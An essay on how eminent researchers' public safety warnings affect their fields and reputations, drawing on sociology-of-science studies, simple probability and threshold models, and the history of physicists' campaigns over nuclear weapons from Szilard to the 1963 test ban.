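# Eminent researchers who press publicly for safety: whether they change their field, and what it does to their reputation

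## How a researcher's standing could give a warning more effect

Scientists have used their reputations to warn that their own field is dangerous and to call for it to slow down, stop or change its priorities. Physicists did so over nuclear weapons, molecular biologists over genetic engineering, and atmospheric scientists over the ozone layer and the climate. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both helped develop deep learning, the approach behind current AI systems, in which neural networks with many layers learn from data.

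A famous scientist gets a hearing that an unknown one does not, but it is hard to tell how much the warnings achieve. Fields also change course because of accidents, wars, money and ordinary new findings, so a warning that comes just before a change may have had little to do with it. Scientists who give warnings also risk their colleagues thinking less of them.

"Standing" here means the esteem a researcher has among colleagues, which shows in prizes, citations, senior posts and deference. Credibility is narrower, and means how competent and honest an audience thinks a person is on a particular question. A Nobel laureate in chemistry has high standing but may have very little credibility on tax policy.

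The "direction" of a field covers four things:

- what its researchers believe, which surveys can measure;
- what they work on, which shows in their papers, grants and choice of jobs;
- what laboratories and companies do, for instance whether they halt a project or add a safeguard;
- what governments require, by law or as a condition of funding.

Each case, from the physicists of 1939 to the AI researchers of 2026, needs to be checked against all four, because a warning might convince most of a profession without changing its experiments, or lead to a law that most of the profession thinks foolish.

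### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton named a pattern that Nobel laureates had described in interviews with Harriet Zuckerman. Eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for work that is just as good. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have are given more and those who have not lose even what they have.

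The laureates had noticed this mostly in joint papers, where readers remember the famous name, and when two people make the same discovery separately. Early in his career, one physicist was irritated that famous men got the credit for things he had also worked out. Later, once he was famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton also retold a story in which the British physicist Lord Rayleigh's name somehow came off a manuscript. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

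Interviews and stories cannot show how large the effect is, and Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behaved like this. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured the effect using a real submission to a journal. Vernon L. Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so their affiliation favoured neither. The journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The paper had not appeared online or at any conference, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

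Reviewers sent in 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses 313 of them, from reviewers whose invitation named no author, so they agreed to review before knowing whose paper it was. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried Inoua's. The shares recommending acceptance or minor revision were 59%, 24% and 10%, respectively.

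Reviewers even thought the same data supported the conclusions better when Smith's name was on the paper. Reviews were anonymous, so nobody could win Smith's favour with a kind one. Huber and colleagues think a halo effect is more likely, in which people who knew Smith's earlier work assumed this paper was good too.

Smith's name also attracted reviewers. Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's were more lenient than the other reviewers, which partly offset Inoua's disadvantage. When reviewers knew the author from the invitation, Smith still did far better than a nameless author, but Inoua did not do significantly worse, so the evidence that fame helps is stronger than the evidence that obscurity hurts.

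Results elsewhere are mixed. For *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. Neither made much difference to the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 survey of the research, describes a computing conference where only some reviewers could see authors' names and affiliations. They were more likely than the other reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. A university's prestige may matter less than a person's fame, or it may matter only in some fields.

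None of these experiments tested warnings. A researcher who heeds a warning may have to give up a project, a grant or a job, whereas a reviewer who recommends a weak paper by a laureate loses nothing, and people look harder for faults in an argument when they would lose something by agreeing with it. Smith's paper was also in Smith's specialty, while a warning about a technology usually involves politics, economics and guesses about the future, where the scientist may know no more than anyone else. And because the experiment used only one famous name and one unknown one, it cannot separate the effect of fame from the effect of anything else reviewers inferred from the names. It does establish that the name on the paper changed specialists' verdicts by a wide margin, even though they had the text in front of them.

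### What happens to a subfield when its star dies

Eminent scientists may also affect a field by keeping others out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by examining what happened in fields after eminent scientists died. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

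The three economists found 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, using an algorithm that compares the subject matter of papers. They compared those subfields, before and after each death, with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%. Papers by everybody else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the fall within five years. Judged by citations, the newcomers' papers were unusually good. The number in the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by more than a third, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but drew on more recent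 ideas from outside, and few built on the star's own work.

Few of the stars seem to have been in a position to block rivals through committees. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in their last five years, and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had not wanted to take on a dominant figure. The rise was largest where the dead scientist had been most eminent, which fits that explanation, though these finer comparisons show only correlation.

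Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences, and they warn against applying their findings to fields that depend on very large teams or expensive equipment. The effect was modest, and the newcomers did not publish more in total, because they moved from other topics. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published version they say that the net effect on society is unclear, because a field may need a strong leader when it is young.

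A star scientist can change what other people work on without giving orders or even meaning to. A star known to think a danger imaginary might therefore keep people from studying it, possibly for decades. That is an extrapolation, since nobody in this study was warning about anything. A living scientist who gives up a line of research to warn about it also differs from one who has died, because the living scientist still has students, friends and opinions that count.

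### Attention and evidence

A warning from an eminent researcher could change a field in at least four ways. It could draw attention to a danger that people had overlooked. It could serve as evidence that the danger is real. It could make it safer for others to say what they already think. And the researcher may control money, jobs and students, and so could change what people work on without convincing anybody.

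Attention is the best documented of these. Merton reported that any one chemist reads about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, so readers need some way to choose. In a study of psychologists, the author's identity accounted for 15% to 23% of their choices. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole scored how visible physicists were to other American physicists: Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38 and physicists without awards 17. Merton added that this attention reinforces itself, because people read an eminent author more carefully, expecting something important, and careful reading tends to find something. But readers who pay attention to a warning may still disagree with it, and an eminent opponent gets their attention just as easily.

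A warning works as evidence when the audience treats it a little like an instrument reading, and considers how often this person would give such a warning if the danger were serious and how often if it were not. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose there are 100 possible dangers, and past experience suggests that 10 of them are serious. A careful expert would warn, on average, about 6 of the 10 serious dangers and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Someone who hears this expert's warning should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the danger is serious from 10% to 6 in 15, or 40%. A habitual critic would warn about 9 of the serious dangers but also 63 of the harmless ones. After the critic's warning, the chance is 9 in 72, or 12.5%, so the warning barely changes the listener's estimate, even though the critic catches more of the serious dangers than the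 expert does.

| What the audience hears (invented numbers) | Probability of hearing it if the danger is serious | If it is not | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful expert warns | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10% | 40% |
| A habitual critic warns | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10% | 12.5% |
| After the expert, a second one warns independently | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 80% |
| After the expert, someone merely repeats the warning | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
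| After the expert, an equally eminent colleague denies the danger | 0.3 | 0.8 | 40% | 20% |

In this calculation, prizes and citations matter only if they suggest that the researcher can tell serious dangers from harmless things, and a brilliant laboratory record may be a poor guide to that.

The table also suggests that counting names can overstate the evidence. Two experts who reached the same view separately raise the audience's confidence from 10% to 80%. If the second expert is only trusting the first, it should stay at 40%, the level after one expert. Real cases lie in between, because eminent researchers in one field read the same papers and often trained in the same laboratories. The thousandth signature on an open letter probably adds very little evidence, though it may add publicity.

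A warning loses much of its effect when eminent researchers disagree. One denial lowers the estimated probability that the danger is serious from 40% to 20%, and people outside the field can't easily see why one laureate should count for more than another. A denial has less effect if the person has a motive to make it. If the person denying the danger owns a business that regulation would hurt, and would deny it with probability 0.7 if it were serious and 0.9 if it were harmless, the estimate falls only from 40% to about 34%.

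People also give extra weight to a claim that goes against the speaker's interests, because it is harder to explain as self-serving. Merton used this reasoning about the Nobel laureates. They were describing an unfairness that benefited them, whereas if they had complained of losing credit to famous rivals, people might have suspected sour grapes. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI impressed many people for a similar reason.

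Suppose the careful expert in the invented example would lose their job for giving a warning. The expert now warns less often, say with probability 0.3 if the danger is serious and 0.02 if it is not. A warning then raises the chance that the danger is serious from 10% to 62.5%, compared with 40% when the expert risks nothing by speaking. But silence becomes less informative. It lowers the chance only to about 7%, compared with about 5% when the expert risks nothing, because the expert now usually stays silent even if the danger is serious.

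Some warnings benefit the person who gives them. A founder who says that their company's product could be dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so they might say it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is not. The warning would then raise the audience's estimate that the product is dangerous from 10% to about 14%. Nobody knows the real values of any of these probabilities, especially for an unprecedented danger. Much of the arguing over a warner's character and motives can be understood as a dispute about how likely they would be to give the warning if it were true and if it were false. Someone who says "she would say that anyway" is claiming that these two probabilities are nearly equal.

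### Permission for others to speak

Researchers who privately worry about their field may keep quiet for fear of ridicule or of losing a grant. An eminent colleague who goes first makes speaking up less risky for the next person. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled how such a process spreads or stops. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, because only then do the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any choice that depends on how many others have made it. In a strike, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

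In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, and the other 99 people stay the same, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter and the riot ends with one person. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

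If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have acted by step *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Small differences can matter with other distributions too. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

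If the people in the square are researchers deciding whether to say publicly that their field is dangerous, all 100 may be equally worried in both squares, even if many more speak out in one. A field's silence is therefore weak evidence that its members are calm. Similarly, if many researchers speak out after a famous person does, that is only weak evidence that the famous person changed anyone's mind. Anonymous surveys are a better guide to what researchers believe than counts of signatures.

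In the model, standing can affect both a researcher's own threshold and how much weight others give to what the researcher does. An eminent researcher with a secure post, money and a prize has less to lose and so may have a threshold near 0. Granovetter gave friends more weight by counting their behaviour double. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 would normally stay out. But if 20 people in the crowd are friends and 15 of them are rioting, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

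The same rule can be applied to fame. If everyone in the square where the riot stopped counts the person who starts it as two people, the two with a threshold of 2 join at once, making an apparent total of four. Those with thresholds of 3 and 4 follow, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. Extra weight for friends did not have this effect in Granovetter's simulations of this crowd, where it rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. Each member of the crowd has different friends, but they all give the extra weight to the same famous person.

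In the model, the outcome depends heavily on exactly who is present, which may not be true of real groups. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city with the even spread of thresholds, about half of them will produce one rioter or none. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that the outcome depends less on who is present once people behave a little unpredictably, sometimes acting before their threshold is reached or holding back after it is. A field's response would then not depend on one particular person speaking, and historians may give too much credit to whoever spoke first.

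### Money, posts and students

Eminent researchers also choose whom to hire, sit on the committees that distribute grants, and train the people who will run the field later. Merton reported that 34 of 55 American Nobel laureates had worked when young under a total of 46 earlier laureates. They said they had learned a sense of which problems were worth a career, and they valued this more than any technique. A researcher who becomes convinced of a danger can pass that conviction on to students in the same way, though the results may take ten or twenty years to show.

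Azoulay and colleagues found hints that the influence a star researcher builds up can also keep outsiders out of a subfield, even after the star dies. Outsiders moved in after a star's death when few of the star's collaborators sat on NIH funding panels, but not when several did. The numbers are small, and the comparison is only suggestive.

This conflicts with the advantage of a statement against interest. Resigning to give a warning makes it more convincing, but the researcher's laboratory, budget and seat at meetings then go to someone who did not resign. A researcher who stays keeps all three, but the audience is left wondering how much the salary influences what the researcher says.

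### What a warning costs the person who gives it

The psychologist E. P. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, described status in a group as a kind of credit. Members earn it by being good at what the group does and, early on, by behaving as it expects, and they lose it when they deviate. If they run out, the others no longer see them as members. This explains how leaders can be both the most faithful followers of a group's customs and the people who change them, because they have built up enough credit to deviate. Hollander also supposed that a person of high status loses less credit than a marginal member does for the same offence.

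On this view, a laureate's career can survive a warning that would end a postdoctoral researcher's. But Hollander made an exception. Leaders have much more freedom to break the rules for ordinary members than to defy what the group expects of a leader. A famous biologist who takes up an unfashionable problem breaks only a rule for ordinary members. If colleagues expect the leaders of a field to defend it before funders and the public, high standing gives little protection to a leader who calls it dangerous. Hollander thought that much then depends on whether the group believes the leader still sincerely wants to belong to it. That would favour critics who go on doing research over those who seem to have changed sides. A leader can also lose status by being cautious, if the group expects its leader to do something new.

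Hollander presented this as theory, without an experiment of his own. He also held that a person has a separate balance of credit with each group. The same speech can therefore lose a scientist credit with colleagues and gain it with journalists, students or ministers, so asking how a warning affected someone's reputation makes little sense without naming the group.

Merton was more optimistic about eminent scientists. He thought their standing works like a ratchet, so that once they reach a certain level they rarely fall far below it. Both accounts can be right if these scientists keep their prizes, citations and invitations while colleagues quietly stop listening to them on the disputed subject. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss of credibility in experiments about scientists who advocate policies.

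## Physicists and nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1963

Scientists in Germany, Sweden and Denmark discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it in two, which releases energy. If each split releases more than one neutron on average, those neutrons can split other nuclei in a chain reaction that could power an electrical grid or a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

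The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, patented the idea in 1934, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money and thought his proposed reaction would not work, which was true of the reactions he then had in mind. When news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he had no job or home.

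Szilard asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the neutrons released in fission. Under his plan, they would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised secrecy with him, but later agreed to go along with the majority. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that physicists could keep important results from the military, but he agreed too, as did leading physicists in Britain.

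Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not withhold its results. Joliot believed in open science, and his group expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They feared that rivals would publish first and that this would make it harder for them to raise money. They had also read a news report which wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the Paris group's main result. Szilard had written in February that he might send a cable, and when none came for weeks, they assumed he had dropped the idea.

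Szilard's low standing also hurt his plan for secrecy. As far as the French knew, only two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter, but he didn't mention secrecy. Most physicists would withhold results only if the others did, as in Granovetter's threshold model, so one refusal was enough to end the effort.

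In April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, scientists in Germany wrote to two government ministries about uranium, and a British physicist decided to warn his government.

Secrecy worked better the following year. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work as the moderator a reactor needs, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go to print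 in 1939, now asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised the secrecy. In the spring of 1940, as a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed that a committee of its research council review sensitive papers before publication. Journal editors sent papers on fission to Breit, he circulated them to a few colleagues, and the committee decided which to hold back. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission, without any legal authority. Henry DeWolf Smyth, in the American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful.

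Breit had a better position than Szilard, but the war probably mattered more. While German troops were defeating the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Withholding papers mainly hurt physicists who had not yet made a reputation. Szilard pointed out that a young physicist who does not publish makes a real sacrifice, and he suggested paying such people extra. Breit planned to publish the papers later with their original dates. Szilard himself came under suspicion. The New York Review of Books quotes an army intelligence report of August 1940 that called him "very pro-German" and advised against employing him on secret work, though he was terrified of the Germans.

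### Did secrecy slow the German bomb?

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's graphite figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured absorption in graphite and concluded that carbon would not work. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is scarce, and never got enough of it. On Weart's account, they would have recognized their mistake if they had seen Fermi's result.

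Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that it was a mistake. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the German graphite had an absorption cross-section, a measure of how readily a nucleus captures neutrons, of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the purest American graphite of 1942. The difference was mostly due to boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers made their graphite from an unusually clean petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. Germany had nothing like it and was short of coke even for steel. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron in April 1941. The army acknowledged it in its review of February 1942 but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

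Park and colleagues have the better evidence, since they worked from the German reports. Fermi's figure was close to what Werner Heisenberg had already predicted for pure carbon. If the Germans had seen it in 1940, they might have looked harder for clean coke, but it would not have supplied them with any. Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper describing the route to plutonium, and that paper might have helped the Germans more. But *Physical Review* published the first step of that route in June 1940, because the two scientists at Berkeley who found it had not seen the connection.

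Katja Grace reviewed Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that he probably slowed the German nuclear project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the secrecy campaign was still the most important thing Szilard did. It got physicists used to reviewing papers for security, a system the government later took over and enlarged.

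### Einstein's letter

Szilard also wanted the American government to start work on uranium before Germany got a bomb. He had known Albert Einstein since the 1920s, when they patented a pump together, and in the summer of 1939 he helped draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Einstein to sign. Einstein was world-famous and had met the Roosevelts, as the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) notes. Szilard later gave another reason for choosing Einstein, quoted in *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* by his biographer, William Lanouette. He said that most scientists were afraid of making fools of themselves and that Einstein was not.

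Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, took it to the White House on 11 October. According to *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium, which met on 21 October.

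The committee did little at first. The army and navy gave it $6,000 in February 1940, and by November it had spent about $3,200 of that on graphite and cadmium. In the spring of 1940 Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that Szilard would publish his reactor paper unless the promised money came. Lanouette calls this political blackmail. The money soon arrived, but the uranium work remained small. By Smyth's figures, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects by November 1941, costing about $300,000 in total, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

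Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that the United States would have built the bomb at about the same time without it. By early 1941 the uranium committee had failed to persuade senior science administrators that a bomb was worth attempting. The impetus came from a British committee, which had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. A British envoy, Mark Oliphant, drew American scientists' attention to this conclusion, and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, took control of the uranium work and expanded it.

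The budgets support Wellerstein. The letter probably had some effect, since it helped secure funding for the early graphite experiments and drew in physicists who might otherwise have gone to other war work. But Einstein's name got Szilard only a hearing and a committee, and a technical assessment persuaded Bush two years later.

The letter did Einstein no harm at the time, but he came to regret it. TIME reports that he told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. By then the government had inserted the letter in many early copies of Smyth's history. Wellerstein sees this as a way of justifying the bomb, since few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought it necessary.

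### The Franck report

By 1945 Germany was beaten, and Szilard wanted to stop the bomb he had urged the government to build. In June he and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate physicist James Franck, wrote a report to the Secretary of War. The *Franck Report* (1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. The scientists argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

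Franck and his colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy. For that, the government had a more senior scientific panel of Fermi, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. All except Oppenheimer had Nobel prizes. The panel concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on 21 June the committee it advised agreed, according to OSTI. There were eminent physicists on both sides, and officials took the advice of those they had appointed, which also matched their existing plans.

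Even the panel did not get everything it asked for. The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used and inviting suggestions for cooperation. The committee decided only that President Harry Truman should mention a new weapon to the Russians.

Szilard then organised a petition to Truman. The army delayed it and, after the war, classified it as secret. Almost nobody outside the project could read either document, so they did their authors little harm but also could not rally the public.

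### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether it should rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and has no natural limit on its explosive power. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee, which met in late October 1949. All eight members present advised against a crash programme.

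The committee gave a determined effort to build a hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never make one, because its only real use would be to destroy whole cities. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing and proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. The committee also thought that existing atomic bombs could deter a Soviet attack.

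The five AEC commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist from Szilard's circle of 1939, campaigned for the bomb, as did Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, leading members of Congress and the military chiefs. Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and they said yes. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work would go ahead. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

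The committee's advice did not change the policy, and it changed what physicists worked on only briefly. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, which Oppenheimer himself called "technically sweet". The committee's report stayed secret for a quarter of a century, until 1974, so its members could not use it to make their case to the public.

Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb later contributed to his losing access to secrets, though it is hard to say how much. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower cut off his access, and the Atomic Energy Commission sent him a list of charges. Nearly all of them concerned his ties to Communists in the 1930s and 1940s, and one his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case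 in the spring of 1954.

Two of the three members voted against restoring his clearance, though they found him loyal and discreet with secrets. They gave four reasons:

- he had shown a serious disregard for the rules of the security system;
- he was too easily influenced by others;
- his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about employing him again;
- he had been less than candid in parts of his testimony.

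The first and last reasons had a factual basis. In 1943 Oppenheimer had told army security officers a false story about an approach about passing information to the Soviet Union, and at the hearing he admitted inventing it. When the AEC commissioners confirmed the decision by four votes to one, the majority cited defects in his character and his associations, and wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Smyth, by then a commissioner, cast the dissenting vote.

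Opposing the crash programme was not enough to lose a clearance, since the seven men who had joined Oppenheimer in opposing it kept their positions and Rabi succeeded him as chairman. The AEC had also known most of the facts about his Communist friends and the false story when it cleared him in 1947, so those were not enough either. By 1954, however, he had powerful enemies, Strauss among them, and the country had become much more afraid of Communists. Lanouette says that Oppenheimer lost his place because his views conflicted with the ambitions of Strauss and Teller. That helps explain why the case came up, but it is a weaker explanation of the evidence against him.

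Oppenheimer permanently lost his influence in Washington, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and most physicists sided with him. Many colleagues stopped speaking to Teller after he testified that he would prefer to see the country's interests in hands other than Oppenheimer's. Each man lost credit with one group and kept it with another, as Hollander's theory would suggest.

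Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that the process had been unfair. For example, the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the AEC. Granholm did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

### The Russell–Einstein manifesto

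In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell responded by drafting a statement that nuclear war might end the human race and that governments must settle their disputes peacefully. Einstein signed it a week before he died in April 1955, and Russell released it in London that July. Nine of its eleven signatories already had Nobel prizes, including Joliot, who had refused to keep quiet about fission in 1939.

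No government changed its policy in response to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. Russell wanted the conferences to grow into a mass movement, while Szilard wanted them kept private and got his way. Because they were private, governments could use them as an unofficial channel, and their influence is hard to measure.

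### Pauling's petition and the test ban

The chemist Linus Pauling, another of the signatories, who had won the 1954 Nobel prize for his work on chemical bonds, gathered far more names for a narrower demand. In May 1957, he drafted an appeal with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon for an international agreement to stop nuclear bomb tests. They wrote that each test spread more radioactive material across the world and would increase the number of children born with serious defects. Pauling gave the petition to the United Nations in January 1958 with more than 9,000 scientists' signatures, and the total later passed 11,000, from 49 countries.

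Much of Linus Pauling's trouble with the government came before the petition. The State Department refused him a passport in 1952 because of his left-wing politics, so he missed a meeting in London on the structure of proteins. His standing did not protect him until he won the Nobel prize, which made further refusals embarrassing, and the department then gave him an unrestricted passport.

Pauling's petition led to a Senate inquiry in 1960, when a subcommittee on internal security ordered him to name the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, risking prison for contempt, and said they might suffer if he named them. Many of them had no prize or permanent job to protect them. The senators dropped the demand but published a report that linked his campaign to Communist causes.

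Trustees of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had complained about Pauling's politics for years. In 1958 he gave up the chairmanship of the chemistry division under pressure from the president, Lee DuBridge, and he later lost laboratory space. DuBridge had been one of the eight who advised against the hydrogen bomb. Pauling kept his professorship until 1963, when he left Caltech shortly after winning the Nobel Peace Prize, feeling that the institute had barely acknowledged it.

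The announcement of Pauling's Nobel Peace Prize came on 10 October 1963, the day a treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took effect. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Lanouette's claim that Pauling's campaign "led to" the treaty oversimplifies the sequence of events.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing in 1958, the year of the petition. But the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and Eisenhower agreed to talks only after his own science advisers told him that monitoring a ban might be feasible. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing despite the petition's eleven thousand signatures. It soon set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

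Fallout measurements explain the 1963 test ban treaty better than Linus Pauling's eminence does. Laboratories found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Edward Teller, who debated Pauling on television in 1958, and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1960, thought the danger from fallout was very small. The public could not easily judge between such eminent people on the number of deaths, but nobody could deny that the strontium was there. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed underground ones, which fits this explanation. But underground tests may also have been left out because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

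The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 best explains the timing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union had rejected almost the same limited ban when the United States and Britain proposed it in August 1962. In July 1963, after the crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, the Soviet Union accepted within two weeks of talks. Its quarrel with China may also have made a deal with the West more attractive.

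Pauling, along with the peace movements and Commoner's group in St Louis, which collected the children's teeth, probably helped turn the measurements into a public demand that politicians had to answer. When Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the Nobel committee, presented the prize, he said he doubted that the treaty would have come so soon without Pauling, though he did not credit him with it. Pauling had asked for an end to all testing, but most of the nuclear tests in history were carried out underground after the treaty.

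### Private advice and public appeals

Physicists inside the government got their advice read by people who could act on it. But when Truman rejected their 1949 advice, secrecy stopped them from making the argument elsewhere. The government could also end an adviser's influence by withdrawing a clearance. It had no such power over Pauling, though his university did. Public campaigners could continue for years, until events made their demand acceptable. Pauling's campaign helped bring about the test ban by making fallout a political problem, and government scientists helped by working out how to detect a violation.

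What the physicists asked for mattered at least as much as their position. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt that an enemy might get a powerful weapon first, and he agreed to investigate. The Franck group and Oppenheimer's committee later each asked the government to hold back a weapon it wanted. Both failed, although they had far more technical knowledge of the weapons than Szilard and Einstein had had.

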